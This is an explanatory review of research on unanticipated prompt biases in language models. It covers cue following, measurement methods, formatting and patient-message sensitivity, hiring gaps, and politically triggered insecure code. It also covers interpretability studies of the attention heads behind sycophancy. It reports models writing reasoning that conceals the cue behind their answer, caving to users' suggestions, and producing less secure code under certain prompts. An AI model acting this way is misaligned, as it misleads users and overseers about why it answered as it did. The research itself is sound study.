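# Unanticipated prompt biases in language models: why they cannot all be listed, and what can be done without a list

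## Cues, biased answers and how they are measured

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt, and its answer to a question can depend on anything in that prompt. Users want some of this dependence. For example, someone who mentions a penicillin allergy should get different medical advice from someone who doesn't. Answers sometimes also change with details that should make no difference, such as a user's offhand guess, the order of the answer options or a stray symbol beside one of them. Researchers call these unwanted influences biases. Developers can test for the biases they think of, but they can miss others.

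*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answered the same multiple-choice question about oil spills with and without a hint. Without the hint, it reasoned that oil spills typically reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt hinted at option B, it reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on net. This reasoning did not mention the hint, so someone who read only the second answer would have seen no sign that the model had argued the opposite without it.

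The hint can be very slight. In another of their examples, a developer claims a $20,000 credit for a farmhouse that burned down before he exercised his option to buy the land. GPT-3.5 chose the correct option, C, when given the question alone. With one sentence added at the top, "Through my experiences, I've found A usually holds", it restated the facts in six steps and chose A.

A *feature* is any property of a prompt, such as a word, the layout or the writer's apparent background. An *undesirable feature* is one that should not influence the answer in a given task. A user's religion, for example, is undesirable in a question about compound interest but can be necessary for answering one about fasting. A *cue*, defined much as in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), is text in the prompt that points to one answer without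 giving valid evidence for it. Option order is therefore an undesirable feature but not a cue. An *inserted bias* is a cue or other undesirable feature that a tester adds to see whether the answer changes, and the *clean prompt* is the same prompt without it. *Cue following* means giving the answer that a cue points to when the model would not have given it on the clean prompt. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.

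A user's guess is arguably some evidence of the right answer, since people who ask questions sometimes know the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, take roughly this view. They regard deference to a user's false belief as a useful behavior taken too far, in which a model revises its answer in light of new information but gives too much weight to a bare assertion. That seems a fair account of user guesses, but it is harder to extend to all the cues that affect models' answers. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three small reasoning models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was a certain option. The professor influenced the answers most, and the dog influenced them about as much as the friend did.

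### Nine biases in one test suite

Chua and colleagues have a suite of nine biases. They say the 2023 work they built on, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, considered three. Several of the nine use a *few-shot prompt*, which shows the model some solved examples before the real question. The last column gives results for GPT-3.5 before any corrective training. For seven of the biases, it shows how many percentage points more often the model gave the biased answer with the bias present than without it. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows the share of answers that changed.

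| Bias | What the tester does | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | Has the user say that a certain option is probably right | 23 |
| "Are you sure?" | Waits for a correct answer, then questions it without naming another option | 50 |
| Post hoc | Writes a wrong answer into the model's side of the chat and asks for the reasoning behind it | 33 |
| Wrong few-shot | Includes the very same question among the solved examples, with a wrong answer | 36 |
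| Wrong argument | Quotes somebody's argument for a wrong option, on which the user claims to have no opinion | 67 |
| Black squares | Puts a black square beside the right option in every example and beside a wrong one in the real question | 52 |
| Hindsight | Asks whether a bet was a good decision, after examples in which good bets always won and bad ones always lost | 34 |
| Distractor fact | Adds a useless remark about a wrong option, such as the place of its first letter in the alphabet | 14 |
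| Option order | Has the model pick the better of two texts, then swaps them | 51 |

(An appendix table in the paper appears to transpose the rows for wrong argument and distractor fact. The accuracy figures support the order given here: GPT-3.5 answered only 13.5% of questions correctly under the wrong argument, against 51.2% under the distractor fact.)

Chua and colleagues added explicit warnings to some of these prompts to make it clear that the biased answer need not be correct. The wrong few-shot prompt includes an instruction to ignore incorrect labels, the post hoc prompt includes a request not to anchor on the earlier response, and the distractor prompt includes a note that the fun fact may be irrelevant or wrong. The answers still shifted, even though the warnings rule out the simplest explanation, that the model took the cue for an instruction.

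Newer models than GPT-3.5 also show this behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and the average share of answers that changed to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reused questions and cues from the suite of Chua and colleagues, and found that instruction-tuned open models switched from correct answers to the cued wrong one at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue. None of these percentages are directly comparable with those in the table, because each study counts something slightly different.

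### The biased reasoning rate

The measure behind most of the table is the *biased reasoning rate*. For a set of questions, the tester picks one wrong option per question and records how often the model chooses it, first on the clean prompts and then on prompts with a cue toward that option. The rate is the difference:

biased reasoning rate = P(cued wrong answer, given the cued prompt) − P(same wrong answer, given the clean prompt)

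If a model chooses the selected wrong option on 18% of clean prompts and 41% of cued ones, its biased reasoning rate is 41 − 18 = 23 percentage points. The subtraction keeps the tester from attributing to the cue mistakes that the model makes without it. The suggested-answer result for GPT-3.5 gives the same difference, with 35.5% on cued prompts and 12.5% on clean ones. The rate's name includes "reasoning" because the models in these tests wrote out a chain of thought that seldom mentioned the cue. Chua and colleagues therefore treat the difference as a measure of misleading explanation as well as of wrong answers.

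Three of the nine biases need a different baseline. "Are you sure?" and option order don't point to a particular wrong answer, so the testers count every changed answer and assume that an unbiased model would never change one. This can overstate the bias, since a model that samples its words at random may also change its answer when asked again. For hindsight, the baseline is a few-shot prompt in which whether a bet won is unrelated to whether it was wise. GPT-3.5 answered wrongly on 13.2% of those prompts and on 47.6% of the biased ones.

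Other studies start from the questions that a model gets right. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues report a *caving rate*, the share of correctly answered questions on which the model switches to the cued wrong option. This can differ from the biased reasoning rate on the same data. For example, on 100 questions without a cue, a model might answer 60 correctly, pick the wrong option that the cue will favor on 18, and pick another wrong option on 22. If the cue then switches 15 of the 60 and 8 of the 22 to the cued option, and the original 18 don't change, the model picks that option on 41 questions. The biased reasoning rate is 23 points (41 minus 18), while the caving rate is 25% (15 of 60). The gap can be much larger when a model knows few of the answers. The same paper also reports the change in the probability that a model assigns to the cued option, which detects effects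 too weak to change the answer.

The size of a gap in percentage points also depends on the starting probability. Guo and colleagues sampled each question hundreds of times with and without a hint and found that the hint's average effect was roughly constant in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that the model picks an option divided by the probability that it doesn't. On a single question, a move from 18% to 41% multiplies the odds by about 3.2. The same multiplier raises 10% to 26%, a gain of 16 points, and 50% to 76%, a gain of 26. So two models with the same underlying sensitivity can show different biased reasoning rates because one was already more likely to choose the wrong options without the hint. The finding comes from models of about two or three billion parameters and describes an average, with wide variation between questions, but it is a reason not to read much into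 small differences between models. Comparing one model with itself before and after training is safer. Chua and colleagues do this by dividing the later rate by the earlier one, so a ratio of 0.5 means that half of the measured bias has gone.

### Why the cues point at wrong answers

In the evaluations of Chua and colleagues, cues always point to incorrect options. The paper gives no reason for this, but when a cue points to the right answer and the model gives it, the tester can't tell whether the model followed the cue or solved the problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports results for both correct and incorrect hints on medical questions. Versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the hinted answer in 99% to 100% of cases when it was right, and in 74% to 85% when it was wrong. The higher rate for correct hints doesn't necessarily mean that the models followed them more often,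 because an unknown part of it comes from the models' medical knowledge.

Wrong cues also allow a larger shift to be measured. GPT-3.5 chose the correct option on about 62% of the clean prompts, so a correct cue could add at most 38 points, whereas the selected wrong option started at 12.5% and could rise by up to 87.5 points. However, the tester must know the right answer in advance, so the method only works for questions with an answer key.

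A more serious drawback is that a test with only wrong cues cannot distinguish good judgement from contrariness. A model that rejected every suggestion, right or wrong, would never give the cued answer. In the 18% example, its biased reasoning rate would be −18 points, which looks better than the 0 points of an unbiased model. To avoid teaching this habit, Chua and colleagues choose the suggested option at random in their training data, so that it is sometimes correct. But their evaluation would not have revealed the habit if the model had developed it anyway.

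Gupta and colleagues close the gap in their paper on cue selectivity by using two separate measures. *Harmful-cue following* is how often a wrong cue makes the model give the cued option on questions it answers correctly on the clean prompt. *Helpful-cue following* is how often a correct cue makes the model answer correctly on questions it gets wrong without the cue. A model with *selective resistance* would score low on the first and high on the second. The distinction matters for current models too. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct, so many of the suggestions Opus rejected were correct.

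Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a correct cue. Gupta and colleagues want a good remedy to leave the model following it. Shapira and colleagues would judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, and a bare guess has no more support when it happens to be right. On their view, a model can ignore right and wrong guesses alike without fault, as long as it still responds to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test this by having the user either insist that the model's first answer is wrong or supply evidence for the correct one. This seems fairer than testing whether the model follows correct cues, since a model cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Helpful-cue following is still useful as a warning, because a model that has learned to discount whatever users assert may discount their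 knowledge along with their guesses.

### Two meanings of "held-out"

Researchers who train a model to resist cues must then test it on *held-out* material, meaning material that was absent from the training. This can mean new questions with a familiar cue. For example, a model trained on science questions that include "I think the answer is B" might be tested on logic puzzles that include the same sentence. It can also mean a new type of cue, such as black squares for a model trained only on suggested answers. Success with new questions shows that the model has learned to resist the familiar cue in general and has not just memorised the training items, but it is little evidence that the model will resist other types of cue.

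Bias-augmented consistency training, the method of Chua and colleagues, removed 86% of the bias from the trained cue on new questions, but an average of only 37% from eight cue types and other biases that it had not trained on. Papers do not always make clear whether "held-out" refers to new questions or new cues. In a 2026 paper on a related training method, Gautam and colleagues reported that two versions of it cut a held-out biased reasoning rate from 18.3 points to 0.2 and 0.5. Gupta and colleagues tested the same methods on new cue types and found only partial protection. They then read the earlier paper's evaluation code and found that its held-out set consisted of new questions with cue wordings from the training data. The two results are compatible, but a reader of the first could easily have concluded that the methods protect against unfamiliar cues. Gupta and colleagues now ask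 authors to state which meaning they intend.

Only the second meaning is of much use for biases that nobody has anticipated. Chua and colleagues argue that because it is hard to predict which biases a model will encounter in use, a training method should reduce susceptibility to unknown ones. They study this by training on one bias and testing on eight held-out biases, which stand in for the unknown ones.

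The held-out biases are an imperfect stand-in for unanticipated ones, because the researchers had to know of each bias to hold it out. Most of the nine came from earlier papers. The researchers also dropped candidates that had too little effect on GPT-3.5, including a few-shot prompt in which the correct answer is always A, and chose question sets on which the model showed strong effects. This selection is sensible for detecting an improvement, but it means that the 43-point average for GPT-3.5 on the eight held-out biases does not estimate how often an ordinary prompt misleads a model. It also excludes any bias that affects some other model but not GPT-3.5.

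## Sensitivities that earlier tests had missed

Somebody had already thought to test for each of the nine biases in Chua and colleagues' suite. Since 2023, researchers have also documented several sensitivities in models that the usual tests leave out. These concern the layout of prompts, the spelling and tone of patients' messages, decisions about job applicants, and the security of generated code. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

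### Prompt formatting

To test a model on a reading task, a researcher has to choose a layout for the prompt. The prompt might have "Passage:" before the text and "Answer:" after it, with a line break or a pair of vertical bars in between. Researchers used to pick one layout and often didn't report which, because they assumed the layout mattered little compared with the choice of model or questions.

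In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption. They varied the capitalization of the labels, the separators, the spacing and the style of numbering, but not the wording. For each of 53 tasks they sampled ten layouts and calculated the *spread*, the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and differences on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, reached 76 points. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more solved examples in the prompt and extra training on following instructions did not remove the effect.

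A test that uses only one prompt layout cannot detect sensitivity to layout, and it can also rank models wrongly. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points with a different layout. Layouts that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so researchers could not solve the problem by agreeing on a single layout.

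Part of the sensitivity came from the scoring. Two common methods are to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, and to search its output for the answer in an expected form. Both can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in other words. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared these methods with a second language model that reads each answer and judges whether it is correct. They tested seven models, the newest of them from early 2025, with twelve prompt templates per benchmark. On a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, but twelve values with so small a standard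 deviation cannot be that far apart. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

This probably explains some of the earlier result too, since Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability scoring. It is hard to say how much, because Hua and colleagues tested different models and did not rerun the older experiments.

Hua and colleagues' data also show some sensitivity that better scoring doesn't remove. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling was not the cause, although a few marking errors may have contributed. Hua and colleagues present the other 73% of questions, where the template didn't affect whether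 the answer was right, as evidence of stability. That is fair for someone who wants a benchmark average, in which gains and losses cancel out. But for a user who asks a single question, whether the answer is correct may depend on the template.

### Typos, spacing and tone in patient messages

Averages are even less informative when some errors are more harmful than others. If a medical chatbot wrongly sends one patient to a doctor and wrongly tells another to stay home, the second error could do far more harm.

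In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how the way a patient's message is written affects the advice that models give. They made nine altered versions of each message in a set of 61 questions about cancer treatment and 147 health posts from Reddit. Five of the changes were mechanical: typos, extra white space, exclamation marks, all lower case and all capitals. For the other four, a small language model rewrote the text to swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the tone uncertain, or make the tone "colorful" (dramatic or exaggerated). The changes were meant to leave the medical facts unchanged.

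GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each response told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have something like a lab test. Because a model can give different advice on the same message, they subtracted the rate at which advice changed between repeated runs of the original message.

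After this correction, the altered messages changed the advice about managing at home by about 7 percentage points on average. Mistaken advice to stay at home, as judged against clinicians' labels, rose by about 4 points. Colorful language had the largest effect, changing the advice by 13 points and raising mistaken advice to stay at home by 6. The figures for extra white space were 6 and 3. An MIT News article, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. That overstates the increase, because the 7 points include changes in both directions. The paper reports a shift toward self-management of about 5 points.

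The white space result seems more convincing than the larger effect of colorful language. Extra spaces cannot change the symptoms described in a message. The researchers checked the dramatic rewrites by hand, but a model that changes a message's tone might also change its content. A clinician might also reasonably give tone some weight. The exact size of every effect is uncertain because a language model sorted all the responses into categories, and clinicians' labels were available for only part of the data. The tested models are also several generations old.

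Earlier tests had missed these effects partly because medical benchmarks mostly consisted of exam questions, which professionals write in tidy prose. Studies of bias in medicine also missed them because, although they altered patients' details, they focused mainly on race and gender. Gourabathina herself began by swapping gender cues in patient notes, and according to MIT News she was surprised to find that formatting errors such as extra white space changed the responses.

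Another reason is that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though mistaken advice to stay at home became more common. Other errors must have become less common by a similar amount. A developer who compared only overall accuracy on clean and untidy messages would have concluded that untidiness was harmless.

Gourabathina and colleagues did find a drop in accuracy in a separate test, in which models diagnosed 1,333 cases presented either as a written summary or through a simulated conversation. Seven of the changes each lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. It is a little odd that capital letters, typos and the removal of gender had such similar effects. The models may be generally fragile, but a processing step common to all the altered cases could produce the same pattern.

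Variation in a model's advice with a patient's writing style is less of an objection to the model if doctors' advice varies just as much. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides cases for comparing models with doctors, which existing medical benchmarks do not allow, according to the paper. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, told MIT News that in follow-up work the same kinds of change did not affect clinicians' accuracy.

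### Hiring decisions with a real company in the prompt

White space had received little attention in medical testing, but race and gender are among the features developers test most. Hiring tests usually compare how often a model recommends an interview for two copies of a résumé that differ only in the candidate's name or pronouns. Earlier studies of this kind found that a simple instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated the difference in recommendations.

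In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) reproduced that result and then made the prompts more like an actual employer's. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. They kept the instructions against bias in every prompt.

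With these details, the gaps returned. Mistral Small 24B, an open model, favored Black candidates by 2 points in the simple test and by 11 points with the text about Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same text. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over four versions of the anti-bias instruction, and up to 15 points for particular versions. Every gap favored Black over white candidates or women over men.

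An obvious explanation is that Meta's description of itself includes phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds, which the models may have taken as a hiring preference. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted these phrases and kept the rest, gaps of similar size remained. The company text also had different effects depending on the rest of the prompt. When the three commercial models had to write some reasoning before their decision, the gap disappeared, and when the prompt also included the top-10% rule, it came back. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the place of Claude 4 Sonnet in the runs with this rule, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

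Removing names from résumés did not eliminate the bias either. Karvonen and Marks gave anonymous résumés a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a predominantly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, in some cases by several points. This result is harder to interpret than the one for names because, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college name can indicate prestige or region as well as race.

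The company text was identical for both candidates in each pair, so it could not favor either of them by itself, but it changed how much the candidate's race affected the decision. A test would miss this if it varied the name in a bare prompt, or if it added the company text but never varied the name. Karvonen and Marks say they were the first to show that such details could bring back large race and gender gaps in models that had looked fair. But realistic detail doesn't always have this effect. They cite a large earlier study that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1% to 2%. Their own prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so the gaps in a real hiring system could be larger or smaller than those they measured.

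### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The hiring study tested a standard feature and a standard outcome. Sometimes, though, a familiar feature affects an outcome that nobody has connected with it. Before November 2025, public tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had mostly checked whether the models could be made to help with illegal activities or give pro-government answers to political questions. CrowdStrike, an American security software company, instead tested whether political words in prompts affected the quality of the code the models wrote.

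CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added phrases to its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The added text might say that the code was "for a financial institution", that the client was "based in Tibet", or both. They tried 121 combinations, including one with no added phrase, and ran every task five times with each one. A language model then rated the security of the code. It classified code as vulnerable or not with 91% accuracy on 85 samples that a human had also rated.

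Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this rise of about 8 percentage points an increase of almost 50%, referring to the relative change (43%). DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. A programmer will see a refusal but may not notice a security flaw.

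The evidence for the code-security effect is weak. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it gives a vulnerability rate for only one combination. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the reported rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. The difference is roughly two to three standard errors, depending on how many answers the baseline includes. That would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only this combination, but it tested 120, and chance alone might produce one difference this large. A consistent pattern across the political terms would be more convincing, but the published figures are not detailed enough to check for one.

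The finding also lacks independent replication. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several approaches tried with a collaborator, including system prompts with much stronger statements about Falun Gong than CrowdStrike's. None reproduced the effect. However, in one of these experiments the model's code counted as vulnerable 85% of the time even without the political words, which left little room for an increase. The replicators also say that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike did not publish many of the details they needed. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence against the original claim.

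In a separate experiment, adding details about an industry did not make code measurably less secure. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1, to write the same kinds of program with and without details from industries such as energy, healthcare and nuclear power. Automated tools found vulnerabilities in 14.0% of the programs from plain prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, a difference that chance could explain. The tools missed many flaws in the categories where they had flagged nothing, but a manual check of 90 programs found no sign that these flaws were more common with industry prompts. The prompts contained no political terms, so the experiment doesn't test CrowdStrike's main claim, but the result makes it less likely that the words "industrial control system" caused the increase.

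CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained its model to follow the government's political values, and that the model then came to associate certain groups with bad behavior in general, but CrowdStrike did not test this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that training can have side effects that appear only with a particular kind of system prompt. Models including DeepSeek-V3.1 were trained on data that contained some insecure code. They behaved well in a standard test with no system prompt, but gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. This supports the general idea at most, because the training was on code and the side effects extended to other answers, which is the reverse of what CrowdStrike proposes.

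### Surrounding code and a 2026 model

Most of the models in these studies are no longer current. Shapira and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 show that newer models still respond to a user's suggestion, but researchers routinely test for this. A coding example with GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, is closer to the cases above.

Coding assistants often work inside a large project that doesn't fit into the prompt, so a separate program selects some existing code to show the model. In *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to fill in a missing piece of code for reading image files, and the researchers changed only the selection. With four of the selections, the model's code passed all the functional tests in every run, but an attacker could exploit it with a GIF file whose width was zero. A fifth selection happened to include the code for another image format, Targa, which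 contained the necessary safety check. GPT-5.4 copied the check, and its code was secure in every run.

The effect could hardly be larger, but this is a single example chosen to motivate the study, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Unlike extra white space, the surrounding code is something programmers want an assistant to learn from. But the missing code needs the check whether or not a similar one appears in the prompt, and the model supplied it only when there was one to copy. Tests of whether the code worked could not reveal this, because all five versions passed them. A security test with only one selection could have passed or failed, depending on which selection it used.

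Some evidence suggests that the wording of the request matters as well. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from coding prompts and found that this changed how often open models wrote insecure code. Some of the removed parts may have carried useful information, though, so the study does not show that the models were responding to irrelevant wording.

### Unknown features and untested settings

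In each of these cases, the earlier tests held something fixed that varies in real use, such as the layout, the tidiness of the writing or the employer. Most of the cases involve a known feature that nobody had tested in a certain setting, rather than a feature that nobody had thought of. Hiring tests already covered race as standard, but they didn't include the company text around it. The politics of Chinese models was also a familiar subject, and CrowdStrike says that the biases it studied were, to some extent, easy to anticipate, but it was surprising that they might affect code. With prompt formatting, researchers knew that they were choosing a layout and assumed that the choice was harmless.

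White space in patients' messages comes closest to being a feature nobody had thought of, since it surprised the researcher who found it. But Sclar and colleagues had varied the spacing of benchmark prompts less than two years earlier, and a medical team that knew their paper could have predicted the problem. Whether a feature counts as unknown therefore depends partly on who is testing and what they have read.

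The distinction is still useful in practice because the two problems need different responses. A developer who worries about a known feature can repeat an existing test in the setting where the model will be used. For hiring, this means changing the candidate's name inside the employer's actual prompt, with the company description and selection rules included. CrowdStrike gives similar advice to companies that use coding assistants, and the advice is sensible whether or not CrowdStrike's result about Tibet holds up. Such tests take time, but the developer knows what to change. When the feature is unknown, the developer can't write such a test and needs either luck or a search method that doesn't start from a list.

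It is hard to tell from published cases which problem is more common. Someone has to notice a feature before writing about it, so published cases will overrepresent the features that are easiest to guess. Karvonen and Marks argue that if race and gender bias can return so easily after developers have worked to remove it, many less closely studied biases probably remain. This seems likely, but their results do not establish it. The gaps they found all favored groups that anti-discrimination efforts usually aim to protect, so the gaps could be a side effect of those efforts. Features that developers have never tried to correct might behave differently.

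## How models come to follow cues nobody trained them to follow

Recent experiments on open models suggest that models also follow cues that no training example rewarded them for following. If so, a developer who tried to predict a model's biases by searching the training data for such rewards would miss many of them.

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* on example conversations, continues with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and often ends with *reinforcement learning*, which scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues asked where in this process cue following comes from. They relied heavily on Tulu-3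 and OLMo-2, two families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage.

### Attention heads and activation patching

A model processes a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer contains several *attention heads*. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. The model predicts the next word from the information at the last token, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, some heads must bring information about the chosen option to that token.

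*Activation patching* tests what a head contributes. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the head's output at the last token, then runs the cued prompt and replaces the head's output there with the saved one. If the answer changes back from the cued option to the correct one, the head was carrying at least part of the cue's effect.

Gupta and colleagues used four cues from the suite of Chua and colleagues: the suggested answer, the post hoc prompt, the distractor fact and the wrong few-shot example. They patched the attention heads in a band of middle layers one at a time and ranked them by how many changed answers each reversed. Then they patched the top eight together on other changed answers. This reversed 92% of the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, however, they had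 also used a fifth of the test answers to select the heads, so 92% may be a little high. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%.

These pooled figures would look the same if each cue depended on a different two of the eight heads. To check, the researchers selected heads using three of the cue types and tested them on the fourth. The heads reversed 81% to 98% of the changes in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma. For unanticipated biases, this is the most interesting result in the paper, because the researchers found the heads without using the fourth cue.

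Some of the sharing may have a simpler explanation. Any cue that changes a multiple-choice answer must change the letter the model writes. If certain heads simply copy the chosen letter to the last token, patching them will restore the clean answer no matter how the cue acted earlier in the model. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes heads that copy whichever option they attend to, and finds that persuasive text works mainly by redirecting their attention. Gupta and colleagues found their strongest heads in Llama and OLMo-2 at the same positions, and they accept that their heads may overlap with general answer-selecting ones.

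Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the two roles in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. In some prompts, the user stated a wrong opinion. In others, the user gave no opinion, but the researchers swapped the option labels so that the right answer had a different letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads from layer 17 onward mattered in both cases, which suggests that they retrieve answers in general. Some earlier heads mattered only when the user stated an opinion, and the opinion began to affect the last token around layer 12. Disabling a few of these early heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely reduced accuracy on clean prompts. The main Llama head in *Many Biases, One Circuit* is in layer 17, so that circuit probably includes both kinds of head. The four cues share a circuit, but part of it may carry out the ordinary last step of answering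 any multiple-choice question.

The circuit also matters much less when there are no options to choose from. On open trivia questions with a wrong user belief, Gupta and colleagues found that patching the circuit reversed only 16% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama, barely more than patching random heads. Chen and colleagues, however, found that eight of their ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same for open trivia and multiple choice. Both results can be right, because a ranking of heads does not show how much of the total effect the top ones explain.

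Broader sycophancy may not have a single mechanism either. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes produced very similar text but had clearly different internal representations and, according to the paper's abstract, distinct attention circuitry. "One circuit" is therefore a reasonable description of how a few models respond to four multiple-choice cues, but the claim should not be extended much further.

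### Cue following in base models

To test whether post-training had built cue following into the shared heads, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads, which determine what a head attends to and how it writes its result, into the fine-tuned Tulu-3. The model then followed cues on 81% to 82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before. Copying weights can change behavior in this setup, since copying the first twelve layers of the fine-tuned model into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%. The difference in cue following between the two models therefore does not lie in those head weights, although post-training may have changed the information that reaches the heads.

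Base models also follow cues, but the usual way of testing them hides this. It presents prompts in the *chat format* that assistants use, with markers that show whose turn it is. Four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of clean questions correctly in this format, which left few correct answers for a cue to overturn. They did much better in plain text. The table shows the caving rate in both formats, on questions that the base model and its post-trained version both answered correctly without a cue.

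| Model | Plain text, base (%) | Plain text, post-trained (%) | Chat, base (%) | Chat, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 58 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 | 19 | 46 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 | 43 | 19 | 77 |

Post-training seems to create cue following in Llama when prompts are in chat format, but it reduces cue following when they are in plain text. OLMo-2 is the only model whose rate of cue following in plain text rises after post-training, and the rise is not statistically significant when the researchers score the written answers instead of the letter probabilities.

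The choice of format has already misled researchers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) concluded that post-training shapes susceptibility to cues much more than pretraining does. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, whose three authors all worked on that paper, now offers the chat-format comparison as one reason for its conclusion. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) supports the newer view. In its tests of four model families, base models gave in to simulated disagreement from peers more often, on average, than the post-trained versions did.

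Like the biased reasoning rate, the caving rate depends on how likely each answer was before the cue. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the firmness of an answer and the strength of a suggestion separately, in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. The *gap* is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the *push* is how much the suggestion lowers it. With a push of 1.5, a model that favors its answer by 9 to 1 (a gap of 2.2) keeps that answer, now at about 2 to 1, while a model that favors its answer by 3 to 1 (a gap of 1.1) switches. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up two to twenty times as large, so a post-trained model can switch less often than its base even if the push is no smaller.

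Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's statement than to that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. But much of the effect of the professor's statement had nothing to do with credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, had between half and all of that effect.

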